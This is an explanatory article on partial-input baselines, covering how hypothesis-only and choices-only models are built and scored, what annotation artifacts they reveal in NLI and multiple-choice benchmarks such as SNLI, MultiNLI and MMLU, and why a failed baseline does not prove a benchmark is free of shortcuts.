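# Partial-input baselines: what hypothesis-only and choices-only models show about shortcuts in benchmarks

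## What a partial-input baseline is and how its score is read

A partial-input baseline is a model that answers benchmark items with an essential part of each one missing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems, and its scores mean little unless the items test the ability they are meant to test. If an item asks whether one sentence follows from another, a model that sees only one of the sentences should have to guess. Yet on many widely used benchmarks, partial-input models score well above guessing. Researchers largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether it discredits the benchmark, whether the same weakness explains the scores of systems that see the whole item, and whether answering this way is always a flaw.

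### Two kinds of item

Most of the evidence concerns two task formats. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, in which case the label is "neutral". The makers of SNLI, a large and much-studied NLI dataset, showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, print one set. Its premise describes a woman with bamboo sticks for sale, in conversation with two men at a loading dock. The three hypotheses, the first two of them paraphrased here, are:

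- Entailment: the dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

A hypothesis-only model receives one of these three sentences without the premise and must predict its label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls this task ill-defined, since a sentence can't entail or contradict anything without another sentence to compare it with. But the wording may still hint at the label, since only the contradiction in this set contains a "not".

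The other format is the multiple-choice question. Here is an invented one, first whole:

> How many chromosomes does a normal human body cell contain?
> (A) 23 (B) 45 (C) 46 (D) 47

and then as a choices-only model would see it:

> (A) 23 (B) 45 (C) 46 (D) 47

The gold answer, the option scored as correct, is 46, and the other three are distractors. Someone who sees only the four numbers can reach 46 in at least two ways. One is to notice that it is the only even number. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) uses this kind of cue as an example of how the options together can reveal the answer. The other is question inference, in which the reader may recognise 23 and 46 as the human chromosome counts, work out roughly what the question must have been, and answer that.

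### How researchers build one

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the standard procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input the model will see.
2. Reduce every item in the training set and the test set to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

A new model is trained on hypotheses alone so that it can learn any regularity they contain. A model trained on whole items may fail when tested on hypotheses alone simply because the input differs from its training data.

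Deleting a part of the input is not always practical, because some architectures need both inputs and some tasks require the model to select a span of the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, therefore kept each architecture intact and removed only the information in that part. They paired passages with random questions, or replaced the passage with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. Many recent benchmarks also lack a training set. For these, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, randomly split the test set in half, trained on one half and scored on the other.

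Large language models can be used as partial-input baselines without training. Balepur and colleagues' ordinary prompt lists the question, the four lettered choices and the word "Answer". Their choices-only prompt omits the question from both the test item and the few worked examples before it. They gave 5 examples per subject on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 10 on HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) and, for most models, 25 on ARC (school science). The examples teach the model the format, and perhaps a little about what correct options look like. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) describes a variant without examples, which computes the probability the model assigns to each option when the question is absent and picks the most probable one.

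Prompted models sometimes give an unusable answer, such as "(E)" to a four-option question. Balepur and colleagues scored these answers 0.25, the expected score of a random guess, because they thought the unusual prompt had probably caused them. Their claims still held when they repeated the experiments with these answers marked wrong.

Training and prompting can give very different scores for the same model and benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it with the choices alone and 41% after they trained it on choices alone. The prompted score reflects what the model already does with such items, while the trained score reflects how much a learner can extract from differences between the benchmark's options. The trained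 score is therefore the stronger test of the benchmark, but it is only a lower bound, because a better classifier might find more.

### Where the practice came from

Several lines of work arrived at the idea separately. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier check on the first three test sets of the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, the forerunners of today's NLI datasets. That check used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The model received both sentences, so it was not strictly a partial-input baseline, but it similarly showed how well a system could do with crude evidence. It also showed that some of the test sets were several points easier than others.

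In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, a natural partial-input baseline removes the picture. On a dataset of indoor scenes, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported 17.15% accuracy for a model given only the question, against 19.43% for the best version that was also given the image. *VQA* (2015) found that question-only models answered about 48% of open-ended questions correctly. It gives the example of a question about the colour of a banana, which a model might answer correctly by guessing "yellow" without the picture.

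In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton tested partial-input baselines on reading comprehension. Models without a usable question passed 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, a set of short machine-generated stories with questions. Such models did far worse on SQuAD, whose questions crowd workers wrote about encyclopedia paragraphs. Kaushik and Lipton also pointed out that many papers credited their gains to a better way of matching question to passage. Without a passage-only baseline, nobody could tell whether a new model did that or was only better at classifying passages. Three groups published hypothesis-only models for NLI at about the same time that year.

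### Chance, sampling error and the size of the excess

Interpreting a partial-input score requires knowing what a model with no useful information would score. Uniform guessing among k options scores 1/k on average, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. When the number of options varies between items, chance is the average of 1/k over the items, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) defines it.

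Uniform guessing is too weak a baseline when some answers are more common than others. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label or picking the most frequent answer position. On SNLI it is 34.3%, barely above one third, because the three labels are almost equally common. On Add-one RTE, a two-label dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, it is 85.27%. Their hypothesis-only model also scored exactly 85.27%, so it beat the 50% expected from uniform guessing only because one label is far more common.

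Luck also moves scores. Let c be the chance level and n the number of items. Each guess is right with probability c, and so has variance c(1 − c). The average of n independent guesses therefore has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c)/n).

A choices-only model that scores 30% on four-option items is 5 percentage points above the 25% expected from random guessing. With 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or about 1.37 points, so the excess is about 3.7 standard errors. Fewer than one in a thousand random guessers would score that high. With 100 items, the standard error is 4.33 points and the same excess is only about 1.2 standard errors, and roughly one in seven guessers would do as well. On a small expert-written benchmark, a choices-only score can therefore be worryingly high or reassuringly low by chance.

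On a large benchmark the difficulty is the reverse. MMLU has more than 10,000 test questions, so a score of 26% would stand over two standard errors above chance while making almost no practical difference to anyone's results. Statistical significance has to go together with a measure of size, and raw accuracy is a poor one when benchmarks differ in their number of options. The usual remedy is the chance-corrected score. With a for the observed accuracy, it is

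(a − c)/(1 − c),

which is 0 at chance and 1 at a perfect score. The formula comes from a simple model of test-taking. Suppose the model can solve a share s of the items and guesses on the rest. Then a = s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives the expression above.

Chandak and colleagues trained choices-only classifiers that scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has more options per question. Corrected for chance, the scores are (39 − 25)/75, or about 19%, and (41 − 10)/90, or about 34%, so the choices alone reveal far more about the answers in MMLU-Pro.

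Reporting the excess as a percentage of the majority baseline, as Poliak and colleagues do, can mislead when datasets have different baselines. By that measure, their hypothesis-only model gained 101% on SNLI but only 32% on SPR, a dataset of sentence pairs generated from linguistic annotations. The majority baseline on SPR is already 65%, which leaves much less room for improvement. With the majority baseline as c, the chance-corrected scores are about 53% for SNLI and 61% for SPR, which reverses the order.

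The corrected score is still not the share of items that the model can solve, because the formula ignores partial knowledge. A model that rules out two of the four options on every item and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model can't answer any item with certainty.

### Information, reliance and legitimacy

Once a score is safely above chance, people draw up to three conclusions from it, often at once. The *information* claim is that the visible part of the item helps to predict the answer. The *reliance* claim is that a full-input model, which receives the whole item, gives its answers because of that information. The *legitimacy* claim is that this reliance is wrong because it bypasses the ability the item should test. A partial-input score is direct evidence only for the information claim.

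Suppose a choices-only model picks 46 on the chromosome item and does well on similar items. The options evidently carry information about the answers. To test whether a full-input model relies on the options alone, we can give it whole items that pair the same four options with different questions. A human egg cell normally contains 23 chromosomes, a body cell of a person with Turner syndrome typically contains 45, and one of a person with Down syndrome typically contains 47. If the model gets all of these right, it is not simply choosing the even number, even though that would have worked on the original item. If it answers 46 every time, it is relying on the options and ignoring the question. The choices-only score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which kind of full-input model we have.

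Whether a model's reliance on the answer options is legitimate depends on the purpose of the test, which can't be determined from an accuracy score. For example, a model that is unsure how many chromosomes humans normally have might choose 46 because it recognizes 45 and 47 as counts typical of chromosomal disorders. It depends on the options and might have failed with other distractors, but it uses knowledge of biology. A model that chooses 46 because it is even depends on the options just as much and uses no biology. Most examiners would accept the first method and object to the second, but an examiner who wanted to know whether the model could produce the number unaided would object to both.

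Published readings of these baselines sometimes combine separate claims. Feng and colleagues take high partial-input accuracy to mean that a dataset is solvable "in the wrong ways", which combines a claim about information with one about legitimacy. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of weaknesses in inference datasets, write that above-chance scores suggest that models learn to exploit the correlations, which moves towards a claim about reliance. This suspicion is reasonable, since a learner tends to use whatever lowers its error. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested it by rewriting premises. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the original premise places her in a green field, so the label is contradiction.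 They rewrote the premise to put her on the ox in the Sahara, which changed the correct label to entailment. Full-input models predicted the new label for most such edits, but not all.

Poliak and colleagues were more careful about what counts as legitimate than much of the later discussion. They allowed that a hypothesis-only model might use background knowledge about the world, which they thought defensible as part of understanding language, though not in the spirit of the task. They objected to models learning irregularities of the dataset. This distinction can be hard to apply to multiple-choice items. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest current models, shown only the four options of a medical exam question, reconstruct the hidden question about 25% of the time. The models may be inferring the question from the options or remembering a published test, and the rate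 alone isn't enough to tell which.

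## Classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone

The three groups that published hypothesis-only classifiers for NLI in 2018 used three different kinds of model and got similar results. Their classifiers scored between 63% and 69% on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but researchers still look for cues in hypotheses in much the same way.

### Ten datasets compared

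Poliak and colleagues made the widest survey, starting from InferSent, a neural network then competitive with the best systems on SNLI. InferSent represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, runs a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions, and keeps the largest value that each component of the network's output reaches anywhere in the sentence. The full model processes both premise and hypothesis this way, while the hypothesis-only version processes just the hypothesis and passes the result to a small classifier, which picks a label.

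They sorted their ten datasets by where the hypotheses came from. In the *elicited* datasets, SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, people wrote a hypothesis for a given premise. MultiNLI takes its premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. In the *judged* datasets, a program or a set of rules supplied the hypothesis and people only labelled the pair. In the *recast* datasets, a program turned the annotations of some other language task into labelled pairs.

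| Dataset | Origin | Pairs | Hypothesis-only (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 35 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | about 55 | about 35 | 20 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 4 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 7 |
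| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The MultiNLI figures come from its two development sets, and the rest come from test sets. The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best full-input result then on record, 80.6%, but that was the score of a single early system, published with the dataset.

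Poliak and colleagues noted that the largest relative gains were on the two elicited datasets, but they found no general trend by method of construction and did not conclude that human writers cause the problem. They left open whether some method would keep telltale words to a minimum. They also thought that MultiNLI's mixture of genres might explain why it was less predictable than SNLI.

Dataset size also makes these results harder to interpret. The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, and the two elicited datasets are the two largest. On the four smallest, the model gave every item the majority label. This could be because the hypotheses contain no regularity or because there were too few examples to learn one, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

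DPR's items come from pronoun puzzles. The premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs" or with "people". Because the hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, Poliak and colleagues expected DPR to favour a hypothesis-only model as much as any dataset could. A person could answer many of these items from the hypothesis alone, in this example by knowing whether dogs or people are more likely to be obedient. The classifier scored 50%, which therefore reflects its own limits more than a lack of useful information in the hypotheses.

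### Two simpler classifiers

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. For a hypothesis with words x₁ to xₙ, it gives each label y the score

P(y) × P(x₁|y) × … × P(xₙ|y)

and picks the label with the highest score. P(y) is the label's frequency in the training data, and P(x|y) is how often the word x turns up in hypotheses with that label. The method ignores word order and treats the words as independent of each other once the label is fixed. It still scored 63.3% on SNLI. It recovered 68% of the entailments and 61% each of the neutral items and the contradictions, so spotting a "not" can't be the whole explanation.

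Tsuchiya ran the same test on SICK, whose sentences, like SNLI's, derive largely from photo captions and are about the same length. The classifier predicted "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test items and did no better than the majority baseline. Tsuchiya suggested that the results might differ because people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-made rules produced SICK's sentences. That is plausible, but the SNLI classifier also had far more training data, about 549,000 pairs compared with 4,500. SICK is also 56% neutral, so the P(y) term favours that label and the classifier needs stronger evidence from the words to predict another.

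The third group, Gururangan and colleagues, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI evaluation sets. They got similar results with two other classifiers. The SNLI result is much the same with all these models, so it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one architecture.

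### Finding the cues

A classifier's accuracy does not reveal which features of a hypothesis predict the label. Poliak and colleagues looked for them with the simplest possible statistic, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

A word is a "give-away" if a high share of its occurrences are in hypotheses with one label. Among the top SNLI words, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "tall" occurs 44 times, 93% of them in neutral hypotheses. On MPE, where the classifier gained nothing, most of the top words have shares between 50% and 67%.

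The weakness of this statistic is that a word which occurs once always has a share of 100%. Poliak and colleagues therefore dropped words with fewer than five occurrences and ranked the rest by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It is 0 for an unrelated pair and positive when the word favours the label. To keep rare words from ranking highest, 100 was added to every count before PMI was computed. Suppose one word occurs in 5 hypotheses and another in 2,000, all of them contradictions. Without this smoothing, both have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, since contradictions make up a third of the data. With 100 added to each word's count for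 each label, the rare word's share of contradictions becomes 105/305, or 34%, and its PMI falls to about 0.03. The common word's share is 2,100/2,300, or 91%, and its PMI is still about 1.0.

In these lists, the top words for entailed SNLI hypotheses include general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "at least". Those for neutral hypotheses include modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "first", "favorite") and words that introduce a reason. Those for contradictions include "nobody", "no", "nothing", "sleeping", "naked" and "cat". Even the most predictive words occur in only a small share of hypotheses, so a classifier needs many such cues to reach 67% accuracy.

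Length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

Poliak and colleagues had asked whether phrases might carry cues that single words do not. To test this, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, collected patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training items and appear with one label more than half the time. Hypotheses containing "video games", for example, are labeled contradiction 85.2% of the time. A classifier that saw only which patterns a hypothesis contained scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that saw only single-word patterns and 67.2% for fastText, a bag-of-words classifier.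 Short patterns therefore account for most of fastText's accuracy.

Some cues have little to do with how people write. In FN+, the pairs labelled "not entailed" were made by replacing a word in the premise with one that had a different meaning, which often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses their model had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly called not entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient, or aware of an event. The model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. That takes some knowledge of what the words mean, the kind of background knowledge that Poliak and colleagues thought defensible.

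### Where the cues come from

Gururangan and colleagues traced SNLI's cues to the habits of its crowd workers, who had good reason to write quickly. To write a sentence that must be true, a worker can generalise, turning a dog into an animal or a beach into "outdoors", or simply delete words from the premise. About 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only model can't detect this overlap, but it can use the fact that the sentences are short. For a sentence that might be true, the worker can add a purpose or a detail that the photo neither confirms nor rules out. For a false one, the worker can negate the caption or say that the people in it are asleep, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is probably a cue for false hypotheses because so many of the photos show dogs.

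The instructions may have encouraged these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave workers one worked example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Its three hypotheses were:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The example entailment generalises and drops the number, the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, and the contradiction moves the animals indoors. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers. Consistent with this, Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, found that when "sitting" is the main verb of an SNLI hypothesis, the label is contradiction 54% of the time. But someone asked to contradict an outdoor photo might well think of a couch without having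 seen the example. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving a second group of workers a different example.

### One hypothesis worked through

Liu and colleagues give an SNLI example whose hypothesis, "The dogs are playing on the bed," matches two of their patterns. Hypotheses that end in "bed" are contradictions 83.2% of the time, and those with "The dogs are" followed by one word and then "on" are contradictions 82.9% of the time.

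Naive Bayes can combine the two cues. If the three labels are equally common and the cues are independent given the label, each label's score is proportional to the product of its two shares. For contradiction this is 0.832 × 0.829, or about 0.690. If the other two labels divide the remainder equally, each gets about 0.084 × 0.0855, or 0.007. The probability of contradiction is then 0.690/(0.690 + 0.014), or 98%. This is too high because the cues overlap (dogs that are "on" something are often on furniture), but contradiction is still clearly the most likely label.

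The classifier correctly predicted contradiction from the word "bed", but that word is unrelated to the contradiction in this item. The premise is "Two cats playing on the bed together." Both sentences mention the bed, and they contradict each other because one describes cats and the other dogs. If the premise had described two dogs playing on the bed, the correct label would have been entailment, but the classifier would still have predicted contradiction.

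Cues can also point to the wrong label. Another hypothesis describes a gentleman with no chest hair who wrangles his way through a toilet seat, and its premise is about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring. The label is entailment, but "no" favours contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" favours neutral (82.4%).

A hypothesis-only score is evidence of how labels correlate with wording across a dataset. It doesn't show how a model would use the premise if it had one or, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, that any particular label is wrong. They also concluded that NLI models "rely heavily" on cues in the wording, but they based this on a separate comparison of how full-input models performed on the items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and on those it got wrong.

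### Later classifiers

The 2018 classifiers started with pretrained word vectors at most. Today's start from language models pretrained on large amounts of general text, and they do somewhat better. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) trained both kinds on the same sample, about a quarter the size of SNLI's training set. Naive Bayes, which uses only word counts, scored 64%, and BERT, an early pretrained model, scored 72%, so counting words was enough for most of what either could predict.

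Training can affect hypothesis-only accuracy as much as the choice of model does. Nguyen scored 69.4% on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scored 61.6% with the same architecture. Nguyen trained for about six passes through the data and Román Jaimes for three, which may explain part of the gap. Román Jaimes argues that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI probably reflects spurious correlations rather than inference. Using Nguyen's score would raise the upper limit by nearly 8 points. The argument also depends on a full-input model with 60% accuracy getting the same items right as the hypothesis-only model, and for the same reasons, which the scores alone don't show.

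*Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, is a dataset collected over three rounds in which writers tried to fool existing models. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 51.0% on the first round when trained on ANLI, well above the chance rate of one in three, although *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes hypothesis-only performance on the dataset as poor. On the second and third rounds it scored 42.6% and 41.5%, close to the full-input model's 43.3% and 43.0%. The same hypothesis-only model scored 51.9% and 54.5% on the two MultiNLI sets without training on MultiNLI, about as well as fastText had done after training on it. Datasets written by different people under different instructions evidently share some of the same cues.

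### Hypotheses written by language models

Many dataset builders now ask language models to write the items. A model has no deadline and no hourly wage, so it might be expected to avoid the crowd workers' shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak tested this by giving SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each wrote three hypotheses for about 44,500 SNLI captions. They also tried a fourth model, PaLM 2, but dropped it because they disagreed with too many of its labels. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each of the three datasets and on the matching part of SNLI, and tested every classifier on all four. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), gives the accuracies for BERT, in per cent:

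| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Labels were much easier to predict from the machine-written hypotheses than from the human ones. A classifier trained and tested on the same source scored 86% to 96% on machine-written hypotheses and 72% on those by crowd workers. The machine-written hypotheses also had cruder cues, since naive Bayes with only the ten most informative words as features passed 60% on each machine-written dataset but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

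The models' hypotheses follow patterns similar to the workers'. They generalise for entailment, add intentions or relationships for neutral, and describe an incompatible activity for contradiction, but their wording is far more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Several give-away words also appear in the guideline example, namely "There" for entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" for neutral in Llama's, and "sitting" and "couch" for contradiction in Mistral's, so copying from the example seems a likely source of some cues, at least for the models.

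Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, reading both premise and hypothesis. They agreed with the intended label for 94% of GPT-4's pairs, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. BERT, which saw only the hypotheses, recovered the intended label about as often. The classifier has apparently learned what each model tends to write when asked for a contradiction, so it can recover the intended label even when the hypothesis doesn't contradict its premise.

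The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models. Many workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, whereas one model wrote each machine-written dataset from a single prompt. The models also handled each caption separately, so they could not follow SNLI's advice against reusing the same sentence. A single worker's hypotheses might be more predictable than SNLI as a whole, and a mixture of models and prompts might be less predictable than GPT-4 alone. In the table, classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses lost between 9 and 28 points when tested on another's, which gives some support to the second possibility. The three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak leave open how much such cues harm a model trained on the full pairs.

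A more recent experiment supports this and suggests that instructions matter. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports on new machine-generated pairs with premises from Wikipedia, some in the style of MultiNLI and some meant to be free of cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, 65.5% on the new items in its style and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. So the generators could avoid the known cues when that was the aim. It is harder to tell whether they introduced others, because a classifier trained on MultiNLI can only use the cues it learned there. In Proebsting and Poliak's table, for example, the classifier trained on SNLI scored 65% on Mistral's hypotheses, while the one trained on those hypotheses scored 86%.

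The same problem affects how some new datasets report this check. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) trained its hypothesis-only models on an older collection of scientific sentence pairs, found that they did much worse than full-input models, and concluded that the new dataset had no hypothesis-only artifacts. But a large drop shows only that the premise helps. In Nguyen's SNLI results, accuracy also fell by 19 points without the premise, even though SNLI has many artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two large Gemma models without the premise and takes these below-chance figures as evidence that the dataset is robust. F1 combines the share of a label's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. If the reported figure is an average over three equally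 common labels, a model that always gave the same answer would score 16.7%, however many cues the hypotheses contained. A low F1 can therefore mean that the model kept choosing one label when it had no premise.

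## Constructed datasets: why a failed baseline does not clear a benchmark

Feng and colleagues argue that a benchmark can still have shortcuts when a partial-input model does no better than chance. The failure only shows that one model found no useful pattern in one part of the items, and there may be patterns that a model can find only by seeing both parts. To prove this, they designed two versions of SNLI that a full-input model could solve perfectly without doing any inference. They point to several papers that conclude from a failed baseline that a benchmark has no shortcuts, including Kaushik and Lipton's, which took the poor results of partial-input models on SQuAD as a sign that the dataset was well constructed.

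### Two datasets with hidden labels

For the first dataset, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every SNLI item and gave each copy a different label. They then replaced the premise of each copy with the name of its label. An item with the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" turns into these three:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Animals are outdoors | entailment |
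| Neutral | Animals are outdoors | neutral |
| Contradiction | Animals are outdoors | contradiction |

A hypothesis-only model sees each hypothesis three times, each time with a different correct answer. It gives the same answer every time, so it cannot score above 33.3%. Old cues such as the word "nobody" no longer help, since they now occur equally often with each label. But a full-input model can get every item right by copying the premise, even though the new dataset looks much cleaner than the original SNLI by the hypothesis-only baseline.

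A premise-only model would expose this trick at once, so the second dataset hides the label from both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pair to match the item's label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
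| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

For example, the premise "A Animals are running" goes with the hypothesis "B Animals are outdoors", and the label is entailment. Every row and every column of the table contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, the three labels are equally likely for a model that sees only the A, because the other word could be B, D or F. The same is true of each of the other five words. A model that sees both A and B has enough information to determine that the label is entailment.

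The original sentences are still there, so a hypothesis-only model could keep using SNLI's old cues and would presumably score about as well as before. Feng and colleagues therefore also describe a more extreme version that contains only the nine pairs of code words. These nine pairs are both the training set and the test set, yet a hypothesis-only or premise-only model can get only three of them right.

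Information theory gives a compact way to describe these datasets. The entropy of the label Y measures how uncertain it is before a model sees anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

For three equally likely labels this is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between an input X and the label is the amount of this uncertainty that X removes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the nine-pair dataset, seeing one code word leaves the uncertainty at 1.58 bits, so the word provides 1.58 − 1.58 = 0 bits. Seeing both words reduces the uncertainty to zero, so the pair provides all 1.58 bits.

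| Dataset | Premise alone (bits) | Hypothesis alone (bits) | Both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as premise | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Nine code-word pairs | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

The best-known case of this kind is exclusive-or (XOR), which has two labels instead of three. The label is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match, so neither input alone gives any information about the label. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses "synergistic" for information that only the combination of inputs provides.

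In a perfect NLI dataset, too, neither sentence alone would help to predict the label, but the two together would determine it. Partial-input models would therefore score at chance on both a perfect test of inference and the nine code-word pairs, so their scores don't distinguish the two datasets.

### One noun from the premise

The constructed datasets prove that such patterns are possible, but a real benchmark would not contain code words. To find out whether real data contains similar patterns, Feng and colleagues trained BERT on three versions of SNLI. In one version, the input was the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise.

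| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone | 70.10 |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6 |
| Hypothesis and whole premise | 88.28 |

They summarise the result by saying that the extra noun solves 15% of the "hard" examples, meaning those that their hypothesis-only model got wrong. That model failed on 100 − 70.1 = 29.9% of the items. The noun raised accuracy by 74.6 − 70.1 = 4.5 points, and 4.5/29.9 is about 15%. This is a net figure, so if the noun also caused errors on items the model had previously got right, it solved more than 15% of the hard ones. The whole premise adds 18.2 points, so the single noun provides about a quarter of the premise's benefit.

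One of the items that needed the extra noun pairs the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying," and is labeled a contradiction. The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted entailment, while the model that was also given the word "camera" predicted the correct label. To see why, Feng and colleagues looked up the training items that each model represented most similarly to this one. For the hypothesis-only model, these were items whose hypothesis says a boy is crying and whose premise confirms it, such as one whose premise describes a young boy crying in a stroller. For the other model, they were contradictions whose premises ended in "camera", including two in which the premise has a child smiling at the camera and the hypothesis has a child crying.

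People in photos often smile at the camera, so in SNLI the word "camera" is a sign that someone is smiling, and a smiling child is probably not crying. But a child might well cry in front of a camera, so the word doesn't contradict crying. The usual baselines can't detect this cue because a model needs part of each sentence to use it. "Camera" in a premise favours contradiction only if the hypothesis is about something like crying.

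Some of the 4.5-point gain probably comes from real evidence about the premise, although Feng and colleagues treat all of it as an artifact because the noun appears useless to humans. In their other example, the premise is "Little boy playing with his toy train", the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the extra word is "train". Someone who knew only that the premise ended in "train" would have some reason to think of toys. In other items, the last noun might be a beach while the hypothesis places everyone in an office, and a person could make a good guess at the label. The "camera" example shows that SNLI contains cues that a hypothesis-only model misses, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from them.

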